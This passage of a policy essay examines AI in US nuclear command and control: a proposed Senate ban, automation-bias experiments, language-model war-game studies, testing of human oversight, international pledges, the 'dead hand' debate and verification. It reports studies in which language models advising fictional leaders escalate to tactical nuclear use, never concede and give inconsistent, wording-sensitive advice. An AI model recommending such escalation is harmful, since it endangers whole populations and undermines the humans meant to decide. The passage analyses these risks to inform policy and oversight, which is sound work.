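The case shows that a supplier, unlike a concerned citizen, controls the product and has an injury it can take to court. But one supplier's refusal is a weak barrier. The Pentagon could turn to a competitor, or it could run a model whose developer has published the weights (the internal numbers that make it work) without asking anyone. A company may also be unable to see how the military uses its model on a classified network. Another fair objection is that voters didn't elect Anthropic to set nuclear policy. A statute would answer that objection, because a company that refused to help build a banned launcher would be following a rule Congress had made.

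### A checklist for the Senate text

The table applies the main questions to the committee's ban. Where the details depend on exact wording, it uses the Coons–Reed bill.

| Question | Answer for the Senate text |
|---|---|
| Could an inspector recognise a breach? | Only in clear cases, because the text bans a "decision" without saying when one takes place |
| Does the ban cover building and connecting a system? | No; Coons–Reed forbids only its use |
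| Must someone outside the programme check it? | Yes for most AI weapons, but probably not for warning or planning software |
| Does the checker have the means? | Doubtful; the testing office had 45 civilian posts in January and faces a two-thirds budget cut |
| Does an update trigger a new check? | Sometimes; the testing office can require one, but reviews last three years |
| Will Congress find out? | Perhaps, through an annual report with no set contents and a repository that depends on honest reporting |
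| Can insiders report safely? | Mostly under existing law, with the usual risks to their careers |
| Is there a penalty? | None in the nuclear clause; military discipline could reach some officers |
| Does a physical barrier back up the ban? | Existing locks do, but the clause doesn't require any for AI |
| Could anyone sue? | Almost nobody, apart from an officer or company the government had punished |

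The Senate text would work best against a launcher that the Pentagon developed openly as a weapon, since reviewers and testers would examine it before it entered service. It would do much less to stop a warning program from gradually taking over a launch decision, and the rule is more likely to fail that way. The most useful amendment, alongside a ban on building or connecting such a system, would require the testing office to inspect all software linked to the launch-order network, whether or not it counts as a weapon. With 45 posts, the office could hardly inspect all of it, so the amendment would need to include funding.

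## Testing whether the human decision is real

Even if inspectors confirm that no software has a path to the launch-order network, a program's output might still determine whether the United States launches. Suppose the program that scores warnings reports a 97 per cent chance that missiles are on their way. The officers on the conference call have a few minutes and see only that number and a map the same program drew. They can take every step the rule requires with no way to check the program and, if it has been right in every exercise they remember, no reason to doubt it.

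This can happen without anyone planning it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI tools move sensing and parts of the judgement into the software and leave people with the later choices. A design review can't detect whether those people are still thinking for themselves, because the controls are the same either way, so an evaluator has to watch what they do when the machine is wrong.

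### Experiments on trusting the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an answer, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their own answer or switch.

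People with the least background in AI switched their answers after its advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A president who has used chatbots but never studied how they fail could be in the group most likely to switch. Participants were also more likely to switch for an AI "still undergoing testing" than for a human analyst described the same way. Because some of the advice was right, these figures measure the AI's influence rather than how often it led people into error.

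In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. Military training may explain the difference, though the surveys were three years apart and chatbots had spread in that time. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure looks too high, because the trial counts suggest it includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

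The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the teammate had "undergone extensive testing and training". Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A nuclear warning program would come with the most reassuring test record the Pentagon could produce, and its officers would have to decide whether to trust it during an attack unlike anything in those tests.

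Serving personnel showed the opposite tendency in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, which is somewhat reassuring about nuclear weapons. But an officer who hesitates to bomb a building full of civilians may not hesitate when he thinks missiles are about to hit his own country. The study also found that features explaining the AI's output reduced the aversion, but explanations that persuade people to accept good advice could also persuade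 them to accept bad advice.

*AI-nuclear integration*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a survey experiment closer to the nuclear case, in which an AI system tells participants that a nuclear attack is likely. It reports evidence of automation bias. A student's survey shouldn't outweigh an experiment with 2,015 soldiers, but both can be right, because how far people trust a machine seems to depend on who they are, what is at stake and what else they can see. In the aircraft experiments, people could look at the picture themselves, while an officer in a nuclear command may have only the score. No existing study can therefore replace a test of the actual command with its actual software.

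### Language models in simulated crises

A further problem with the option ranker and the briefing writer is that a language model's advice might favour escalation. In an early set of war games, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), most of the models that ran fictional countries escalated, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes those escalations as sudden and without a reliable pattern.

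In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of the games, and strategic nuclear strikes were threatened in 76 per cent. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one. In the other two, a rule that simulates accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. No model chose any of the eight options to concede something, even when it was losing. Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. It used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is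 worrying for software that might advise a president while missiles are in flight.

The rules of the game gave a model trying to win good reason to escalate, because the side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country with nuclear weapons on the last move of a game against a country that had none. Launching always won, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it recommended launching in 40 per cent of English runs, but adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised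 that to 93 per cent. Someone setting up a briefing tool might add such an instruction without considering that it could change the advice.

The largest of these studies found much less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to choose between fixed options in 151 scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

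Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in nearly half of such games. Payne's rules and the tendency of one escalation to lead to another probably account for much of the rest.

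The models' inconsistency is more relevant to a nuclear command than either rate. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An aide who asked once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. The models also chose nuclear options at an average rate of 31 per cent when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in the two countries' strategies.

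Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people. They cite an earlier US–China war game that made this comparison and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but it offered no nuclear options. None of these simulations included a president, an adviser who objected, a two-person rule or a risk to anyone's life. Computer Weekly notes that Payne's study did not directly test how people interact with AI when they decide on a nuclear strike. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions on the use of force, but testing that claim would require human participants.

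Simulations are still useful for rejecting a particular product. If an AI model that writes briefings gives different advice when the language or deadline changes, or when the same test is repeated, STRATCOM has enough reason not to use it. A model that passes could still be unsafe, because the instructions, documents and tools it is given in a real command could change its answers. Developers have also released newer models since these studies, so testers would have to repeat the tests on whatever version the Pentagon planned to install.

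### What Petrov's decision can't prove

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in the bunker that monitored his country's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said he hadn't been certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

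Petrov had a second source of evidence, he knew how the warning system could fail, and he had his own idea of what an attack would look like. A modern command could lose all three even with an officer still on duty. Software that merges satellite and radar data into one score hides any disagreement between them. A program with an excellent record gives officers little reason to learn its faults, and if they train only on its simulations, their idea of an attack also comes from the program.

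The Petrov case, which people often cite as proof that a human in the loop works, is a single trial. Even if officers overruled only half of all false alarms, a single trial would still end well half the time. His story is also famous because he was right, and if he had dismissed a real attack for the same reasons, people might now cite him as an argument for automation. He also didn't control the missiles, so his superiors might have caught the error even if he had believed the satellite warning.

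### How to test a command

Evaluators can create more trials by planting false alarms in exercises. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by occasionally inserting the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag. Nuclear commanders can't safely do this on live equipment, as the NORAD training tape incident showed in 1979, so the exercises have to run on an isolated copy of the system. The officers will then know that nothing is at stake, which probably makes them more willing to doubt the machine, and the results will look better than they would in a real crisis. Evaluators can reduce this problem by not telling the officers which exercises contain an error. They also need to include alarms that correctly report a simulated attack, or a team could get a perfect score by rejecting every alarm.

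Pogrebna and Paul describe a small step toward such testing in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*. At a European Leadership Network workshop, participants including military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. A test of a nuclear command would need its own personnel as participants.

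To find out how much the AI contributes to a decision, an evaluator could give three similar teams the same raw sensor data. One team would also see an AI score putting the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, another would see a score of 95 per cent, and the third would have no AI. If the first two teams reached opposite conclusions, the score would be determining their decisions. The team without AI would show whether the software improved on unaided judgement. The evaluator should also record how long each team deliberated and whether anyone asked to see the underlying data.

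The results should include two override rates, the share of the machine's errors that people reject and the share of its correct outputs that they reject. An officer who overrules everything does well on the first but badly on the second. Kahn and colleagues' experiment shows how to collect these numbers, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A command could do the same by having an analyst record a judgement from the raw data before the score appears. This would take a little time but give investigators a record of what the analyst thought without the machine's influence.

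One or two exercises would prove very little. To be 95 per cent confident that a team catches at least nine in ten machine errors, an evaluator would need to see it catch 29 planted errors in a row. For 99 in a hundred, the team would need to catch 299 in a row. A warning crew on regular shifts could complete 29 tests in a year or two, but no president will complete that many. Since evaluators can test advisers thoroughly but can hardly test the president, the rule should make sure that the advisers' doubts reach the president. For example, it could require the briefing to include the strongest evidence that the alarm is false.

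Testers also have to check that a second source of warning is independent. Two sensors aren't independent if the same program interprets both, since one fault could produce two matching false reports. Testers could disconnect one source during an exercise, or feed it contradictory data, to see whether the officers notice.

### Whether better AI would make the decision safer

Supporters of AI can reply that people also make mistakes, and that good software would prevent some of them. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The opposite happened in 2003, when failures in the Patriot air defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz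 and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its settings.

Suppose the present warning program produces 100 false alarms over a long series of exercises. Officers catch 90 per cent of them, and the other ten reach the president as reports of a real attack. If a new AI program produces only 20 false alarms in the same exercises, how much it helps depends on how alert the officers remain.

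| Program | False alarms | Share officers catch | False alarms that reach the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present program | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| New AI, officers as alert as before | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| New AI, officers less alert | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| New AI, officers mostly trust it | 20 | 40% | 12 |

A program with a fifth of the errors can therefore leave the president worse off if officers stop checking it. This danger is realistic, because a research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The new program's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because engineers remove the obvious ones first.

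A second reviewer helps less when both officers rely on the same data. With the present program, a second officer who independently caught 90 per cent of the false reports the first one missed would cut ten of them to one. But if six of the ten look convincing on the screen that both officers use, neither can catch those six. Giving the second officer a different source of data would help more than adding a third officer at the same screen.

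Faster analysis gives leaders more time to think only if they use the saved time for that, and recent experience with conventional weapons suggests they may not. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war with Iran, the US military used its Maven system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped it attack thousands of targets in a short period. In earlier use, 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If nuclear commands made similar staff cuts, they would lose many of the people who might notice a mistake, and evaluators could no longer assemble a team that could work without the AI.

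Unlike in a bombing campaign, a commander who receives a nuclear warning sooner has no list of further targets to get through, so the extra minutes might go to deliberation. Exercises could show whether they do by measuring how much time the president and his advisers have left after the warning arrives and how they use it. If a new program gives them three more minutes, STRATCOM could reserve those minutes for deliberation in the conference procedure before planners use them for something else.

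## Persuading other nuclear states to accept the rule

A false alarm in another country's launch software could destroy an American city, however well STRATCOM trains and tests its officers. Eight other states have nuclear weapons, and no treaty forbids any of them from letting a machine decide whether to launch. Britain, France, China and India have publicly accepted that people should make the decision, but their statements differ in wording and are not legally binding.

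### What governments have promised

In their working paper for the August 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the United States, Britain and France made the widest promise, to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Like the Pentagon's posture review two months later, the promise covers warning and advice, but any of the three countries can drop it. The conference ended without agreement, and so did the next one, in May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

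China has accepted a narrower principle. On 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office, he and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That would rule out letting a machine make the decision, but it leaves China free to use AI to score warnings, rank options or write briefings.

Summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, spread the 2022 wording. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a document containing it. China attended but didn't endorse the document, and Russia wasn't invited. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the final declaration. The United States had also put the nuclear sentence into its own declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it from the version that other governments endorsed that November,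 probably to make the rest easier to sign.

Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India's government, told the United Nations on 19 October 2026 that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India also said it was ready to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement, but it described human control over nuclear use only as a principle.

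### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly's final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" human control and oversight of the command systems themselves. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that rule out autonomous launch decisions, and to report voluntarily on how they carry those policies out. A resolution of this kind is only a recommendation, even though it uses the word "demands".

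The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, and so did India and Pakistan if RSIS counts them as nuclear weapon states.

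The United States, Britain and France voted against a text that cites their promises. They may have objected to the parts that go beyond those promises. The demand covers whole command systems, and the preamble calls nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war, which nuclear states seldom endorse. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American and Russian governments also opposed a second resolution on military AI, so the nuclear subject may not have been the main problem. A vote against the resolution therefore shows that a government didn't want to publish a policy because the Assembly asked for one, but it is poor evidence that the government wants machines to launch its missiles.

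### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have made more progress with each other. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the subject as the "risks and benefits" of the technology and don't mention nuclear weapons. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

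Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. He added that neither side would launch a major military operation without a person involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

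Even if both leaders remember the conversation as Bessent does, their agreement is weaker than Biden's because a person can be "involved" without deciding anything. It is broader, however, because it covers every major military operation.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text doesn't mention AI. The declaration has no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Still, it includes Russia, which the 2022 and 2024 statements did not.

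| State | Position on who decides | Form | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control of actions that inform or execute the decision (2022); of the decision itself (2024) | Policy, plus the statement in section 1638(b) | Against |
| Britain | Same as the United States in 2022 | Policy | Against |
| France | Same as the United States in 2022 | Policy | Against |
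| China | Human control of the decision (2024) | Joint statement with the United States | Abstained |
| India | Humans should take the decision (2026) | Speech | Did not vote against |
| Pakistan | Joined neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement | – | Did not vote against |
| Russia | Joined neither | – | Against |
| Israel | Joined neither | – | Against |
| North Korea | Joined neither; its law provides for "automatic" retaliation | Statute (2022) | Against |

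Israel would find a pledge awkward because it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

### National laws outside the United States

North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces runs counter to the rule. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons, and provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" may mean that officers would carry out standing orders, much like the commanders Eisenhower authorised. But the law would equally permit a machine armed in advance to launch the strike.

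Elsewhere, human control rests mainly on policy and on older rules about who commands the weapons. Under a French decree, the chief of the defence staff carries out the president's order. India's 2003 doctrine allows only civilian political leaders to authorise a nuclear strike. Pakistan passed a law on its National Command Authority in 2010, before AI in nuclear command was much of an issue. In 2022 the British defence ministry promised to keep the country's nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI its systems used. Rules like these name a person or body to decide, but they leave open whether that person or body could decide in advance.

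The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The Act therefore would not stop France, the only member with nuclear weapons, from putting a language model into its nuclear command. A British or Chinese sponsor of a statutory ban would have to write a new one or borrow one of the American drafts.

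### The argument for an automated response

Most governments that have spoken about autonomous launch reject it, but it has serious advocates. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might have to build an automated system because new Russian and Chinese weapons were reducing the time a president has to respond, which they thought might soon be six minutes at most.

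They considered three other solutions first. The United States could make its forces tough enough to absorb a surprise attack and then retaliate, which would mean accepting many American deaths and changing an expensive modernisation plan. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little time and would want to negotiate. The fourth option was for the president to approve responses in advance and let AI detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it.

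This goes further than the pre-armed launcher, which fires if its links to the country's leaders fail. Lowther and McGiffin's system would also judge the attack, combining the warning scorer and the option ranker with the power to launch. They admitted that AI had failed in numerous ways and that nobody could train it on repeated nuclear wars. They said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever solution the country chose.

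O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat had hardly changed. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long route, so it would give the president more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could hit a port but couldn't reach STRATCOM in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could arrive with little warning, but Soviet submarines had posed the same danger for decades. In each case, American missile submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

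O'Brien also doubted that software could judge an attack from the data it would have. An enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. By contrast, a program that plays the board game Go, one of Lowther and McGiffin's examples, always has the correct position of every piece. O'Brien did want AI to help analysts. As an example, he noted that in 1962 American intelligence had photographs of the same Soviet ship loading at a nuclear warhead storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis.

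His cheaper remedies include mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government is gone, which British submarines already carry. These address the real problem Lowther and McGiffin raised, the death of the leadership, without needing a machine to recognise a war. The six-minute case is also weaker than it looks. An attack that leaves a president too little time to check the evidence also leaves the software little time to gather more, so the software would decide faster but on the same doubtful data.

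In 19FortyFive's *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation*, McGiffin and Lowther later compared pre-planned responses with a patient's written instructions for doctors. The comparison fits sealed orders better than it fits a launcher, because doctors read the instructions at the bedside and can see whether the patient is dying.

### Does an automated threat frighten people more?

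A government might also automate its weapons to win a confrontation. Nuclear threats are hard to believe, because carrying one out against another nuclear state would probably be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows he must swerve to prevent a crash. An automated launch system that nobody can stop might work in the same way.

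*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. This first threat was vague and didn't mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one form of this threat, people kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one form, while members of parliament saw both in random order.

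Explicit threats, whether automated or not, worked better than the vague one. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows the added effect of automating an explicit threat.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Fear of an accidental launch |
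|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Up about 12 percentage points | Up; 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 11% | Up about 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Up | No clear change | Up |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No clear change (39.1%, against 38.5%) | Up; support for crossing the line fell about 9 points | No clear change |

In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the two later experiments because a real system might have an override. Removing it made those experiments harder tests.

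Automation made the politicians more willing to back down, even though they thought it made a nuclear strike hardly any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are tentative because the study had only 117 participants and described a fictional war. The average change was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

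Two features of the experiments limit what a government could conclude from them. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real rival would struggle to prove this about software. The threat was meant to protect a conquest, and the experiments didn't test whether it would deter a nuclear attack on the United States, which was Lowther and McGiffin's aim. The results are therefore better evidence of why an aggressor might be tempted to automate than of whether the United States should.

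Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. They made the British public more hostile to Russia, keener on military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. In the first experiment, automation didn't clearly strengthen these reactions, so a leader who had already decided to make an explicit threat might see little reason not to automate it.

### What a one-sided ban would give away

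McGiffin and Lowther object that Markey and Lieu's bill might leave the advantage to Russia or China if automation can help a state win a confrontation. They argue that the United States should stop telling its rivals what it won't do, because uncertainty helps to deter them. They also say the bill would block software that processes warning data faster, but they misread it, because software that scores warnings would remain legal.

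McGiffin and Lowther's point about uncertainty is more serious. An enemy planning to kill the American leadership might hesitate if a machine could still retaliate. They say the United States stopped aiming at Soviet leaders after learning of Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if those leaders died. But submarines with sealed orders also create that uncertainty, and a ban on machine decisions would not affect them.

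Schelling's game also gives the United States little reason to copy a rival that automates first. After one driver throws away the steering wheel, the other can still swerve to prevent a crash, unless he has thrown his away too. Under a ban, the United States does give up the chance to automate first and whatever advantage that would bring in a crisis. The British experiments suggest that this advantage is real but modest among people who would make such decisions.

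A ban also reduces the danger of an accident even if no other country adopts one. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated launcher has a one in a thousand chance each year of firing by mistake. Over 30 years, one launcher would have about a 3 per cent chance of starting a war, and two launchers in rival countries about 6 per cent. If the United States gave up its launcher and Russia kept one, the danger would fall by about half. Cutting warheads unilaterally is harder, because it can leave the country that cuts them weaker.

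McGiffin and Lowther's last argument is that if the United States rules out an automated system, Russia and China will lose any incentive to negotiate about theirs and will take the restraint for weakness. The best precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which they cited in 2019. The Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of missiles after the United States had put its own in Europe. But the American missiles already existed, and Soviet leaders badly wanted them gone. An automated launcher that the Pentagon has promised since 2022 not to use gives the United States much less leverage. To gain more, the United States would have to start building one and risk an accident while it waited for an offer.

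Events since 2022 also count against the claim that restraint prevents agreement. The United States promised human control first, and China joined it in a narrower promise two years later. The American promise didn't stop Xi from agreeing, though it may not have persuaded him either, since he may have wanted a success at his last meeting with Biden. A president who still worried about losing leverage could save other concessions for negotiations, such as limits on AI in targeting or details of how American commanders check their warning software.

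### When a promise changes what a state does

Foreign leaders, like American presidents, have reason to want this rule, because a machine that decided would take the launch decision away from them. Kim's law puts his personal command first for the same reason. If most leaders feel this way, they give up little by accepting a ban, which makes one easier to negotiate but also means that a government can sign it without changing anything.

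One test of whether a promise changes behaviour is whether it rules out something the government would otherwise do. Few leaders would hand the launch decision to software unless they expected to die in a surprise attack or doubted that their officers would obey a last order. Perimeter and the North Korean law both deal with that situation. The 2024 statement doesn't clearly cover it because, like the American bills, it doesn't specify when a person has to decide.

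Military staffs also want faster warning and advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. He fears that commanders under pressure will rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits specify which decisions belong to people. The American, British and French promise addresses this risk on paper, but none of the three countries has publicly identified a program that it stopped or redesigned to comply.

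The 2024 statement therefore probably records what both governments meant to do anyway. The General Assembly went further and asked for a published policy and an account of how it works, which outsiders could compare with a state's conduct. No nuclear weapon state voted for that. India's case is less clear, because India has stated the principle openly but hasn't said how it applies it.

A promise that only records existing practice can still be useful. It gives officers and legislators words to quote if a later leader wants to change course, and it may reassure a rival that suspects the other side of automating its launch decisions. That reassurance matters because a government that expects its enemy to launch faster has a reason to speed up its own response. There is no direct evidence that the 2024 statement reassured any rival.

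American negotiators could get more from the two dialogues promised in 2026 by asking for specific wording. With China, they could start by writing down what Bessent described, replacing "involved" with a requirement that a person decide on any nuclear launch after the events that prompt it. China would then have to accept or refuse a ban on arming a launcher in advance, which it has not had to do so far. The negotiators could propose the same wording to Russia in the talks on nuclear risks. Accepting it would be harder for Russia, which would have to explain how Perimeter complies. The other governments would at least learn from a refusal that the promise required a real change.

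## Verifying that another state keeps the rule

If Russia or China accepted a ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons, American officials would want evidence that it was complying. They have no right to seek that evidence today, because no state has signed anything an inspector could enforce. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes even the Biden–Xi statement as the same sentence in two accounts of a meeting rather than an agreement.

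### What an inspector would have to show

An inspector could try to show that a country has no automatic launch mode, or that it has one but keeps it switched off. To show that none exists, the inspector would have to search every command post, backup bunker and program that could send a launch order, because the breach could be in any one of them. Checking that a known mode is off is much easier, but the result holds only while the inspector is watching. A government would probably switch the mode on in a crisis, when it would also be most likely to send foreign inspectors home.

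Neither check would reveal how much a foreign leader relies on advisory software. Measuring that would take dozens of exercises with the country's own officers, which no nuclear state would let a rival run.

### What New START could count

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to conduct 18 inspections a year. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications about their weapons, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

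The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how the most useful inspections worked. The host country declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. Because the inspectors might pick any missile, a host that made a false declaration risked being caught.

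Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia closed all its sites to inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, having last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The State Department could no longer certify that Russia was complying. It still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this estimate came from satellites and other intelligence.

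The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year without verification, but Trump didn't take up the offer. In December there were still no negotiations on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

A single automatic launch mode is enough to break the rule, so an inspector who misses it misses the whole breach. Warhead counts leave more room for error, since 20 more or fewer out of 1,550 would change little.

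### Why software is harder to inspect

Inspectors at a uranium plant can take measurements to determine whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones. Inspectors examining a computer in a command bunker would have the same problem.

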